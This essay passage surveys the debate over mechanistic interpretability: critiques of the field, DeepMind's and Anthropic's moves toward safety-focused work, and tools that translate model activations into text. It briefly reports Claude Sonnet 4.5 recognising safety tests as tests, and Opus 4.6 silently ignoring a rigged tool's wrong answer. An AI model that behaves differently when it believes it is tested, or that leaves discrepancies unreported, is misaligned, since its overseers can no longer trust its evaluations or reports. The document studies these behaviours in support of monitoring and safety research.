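Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the whole programme is a mistake in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 essay in *AI Frontiers*. They say that years of research have produced little of practical use, and that complex systems such as brains and the weather rarely reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They prefer to start with patterns across a whole network that correspond to concepts or behaviours, and to study its smaller parts only where that helps.

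*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) gives some support to this view. Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. They found attention heads that pick out the letter of the correct answer, and they described compactly what those heads represent. But when they replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random letters, the description only partly explained the heads' behaviour.

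In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on safety problems. The team, led by Neel Nanda, who had earlier reverse-engineered modular addition, now measures progress with experiments on tasks that stand in for those problems. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. That model often recognised safety tests as tests, so researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested and checked whether it behaved worse, which they could do without knowing the steps by which it recognised a test.

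Others have become more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the evidence that persuaded many researchers, himself included, that individual neurons are hopeless to interpret. The most famous example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was that networks run out of neurons and pack unrelated concepts into the same one. Cammarata instead blames correctable flaws in that network's design and weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but ordinary design improvements raised the share to between 99% and 100%, with no change to the network's size or training data. He thinks we can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, but presents this as a working hypothesis.

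testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises a related result from Goodfire. In one kind of language model, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, so relatively few neurons do most of the work on any given text. The post praises this research but recalls that the original purpose of the field was to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron's activity on familiar text may not be a good guide to those.

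Cammarata's results would remove a major obstacle, because nobody can describe a computation whose parts they can't interpret. But the results mainly help to name the quantities inside a network, and a list of what every transistor in a processor responds to would still not explain how the processor runs a program. The doubters point to slow progress and partial explanations, which are good reasons for a safety team to choose other projects but don't show that a complete account is impossible.

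### Putting internal activity into words

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year after DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why its models misbehave. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going well. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on such tools, although the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

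A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first receives the list of numbers at one point in a model and writes a short description. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' evaluation, the systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

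The descriptions can be very useful for finding causes. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its internal activity mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the user's first language were Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers, and they found such data.

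Researchers can also intervene on a model by editing a description. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching edits elsewhere in it. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model then tended to end the line with "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time.

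Many of the claims in these descriptions are false. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's finding that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 28% of those about names and 24% of those about details were. The post also describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Training normally starts from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a text, but the experimenters asked Claude for false guesses instead. The resulting system recovered 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for the normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible.

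Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a description is true. The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have given the second model enough information. The problem may be milder in larger systems, since the experiment used one small model and little training data, and the normal system's claims were far less plausible than those for Opus 4.6.

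Another of Anthropic's tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts from a model's middle layers using gradients averaged over many positions in many texts. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that discards noisy gradients and uses ideas from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method first developed for importance maps. This version is better than the original at finding the intermediate quantities a model uses in its reasoning. That helps with the first demand, but a list of quantities doesn't include the steps that connect them.

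Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their descriptions, which cover what a model represents at one point but can't currently reveal "the algorithms a model implements". They ran into it when they gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which showed that the final answer drew on both numbers, but more strongly on the model's own.
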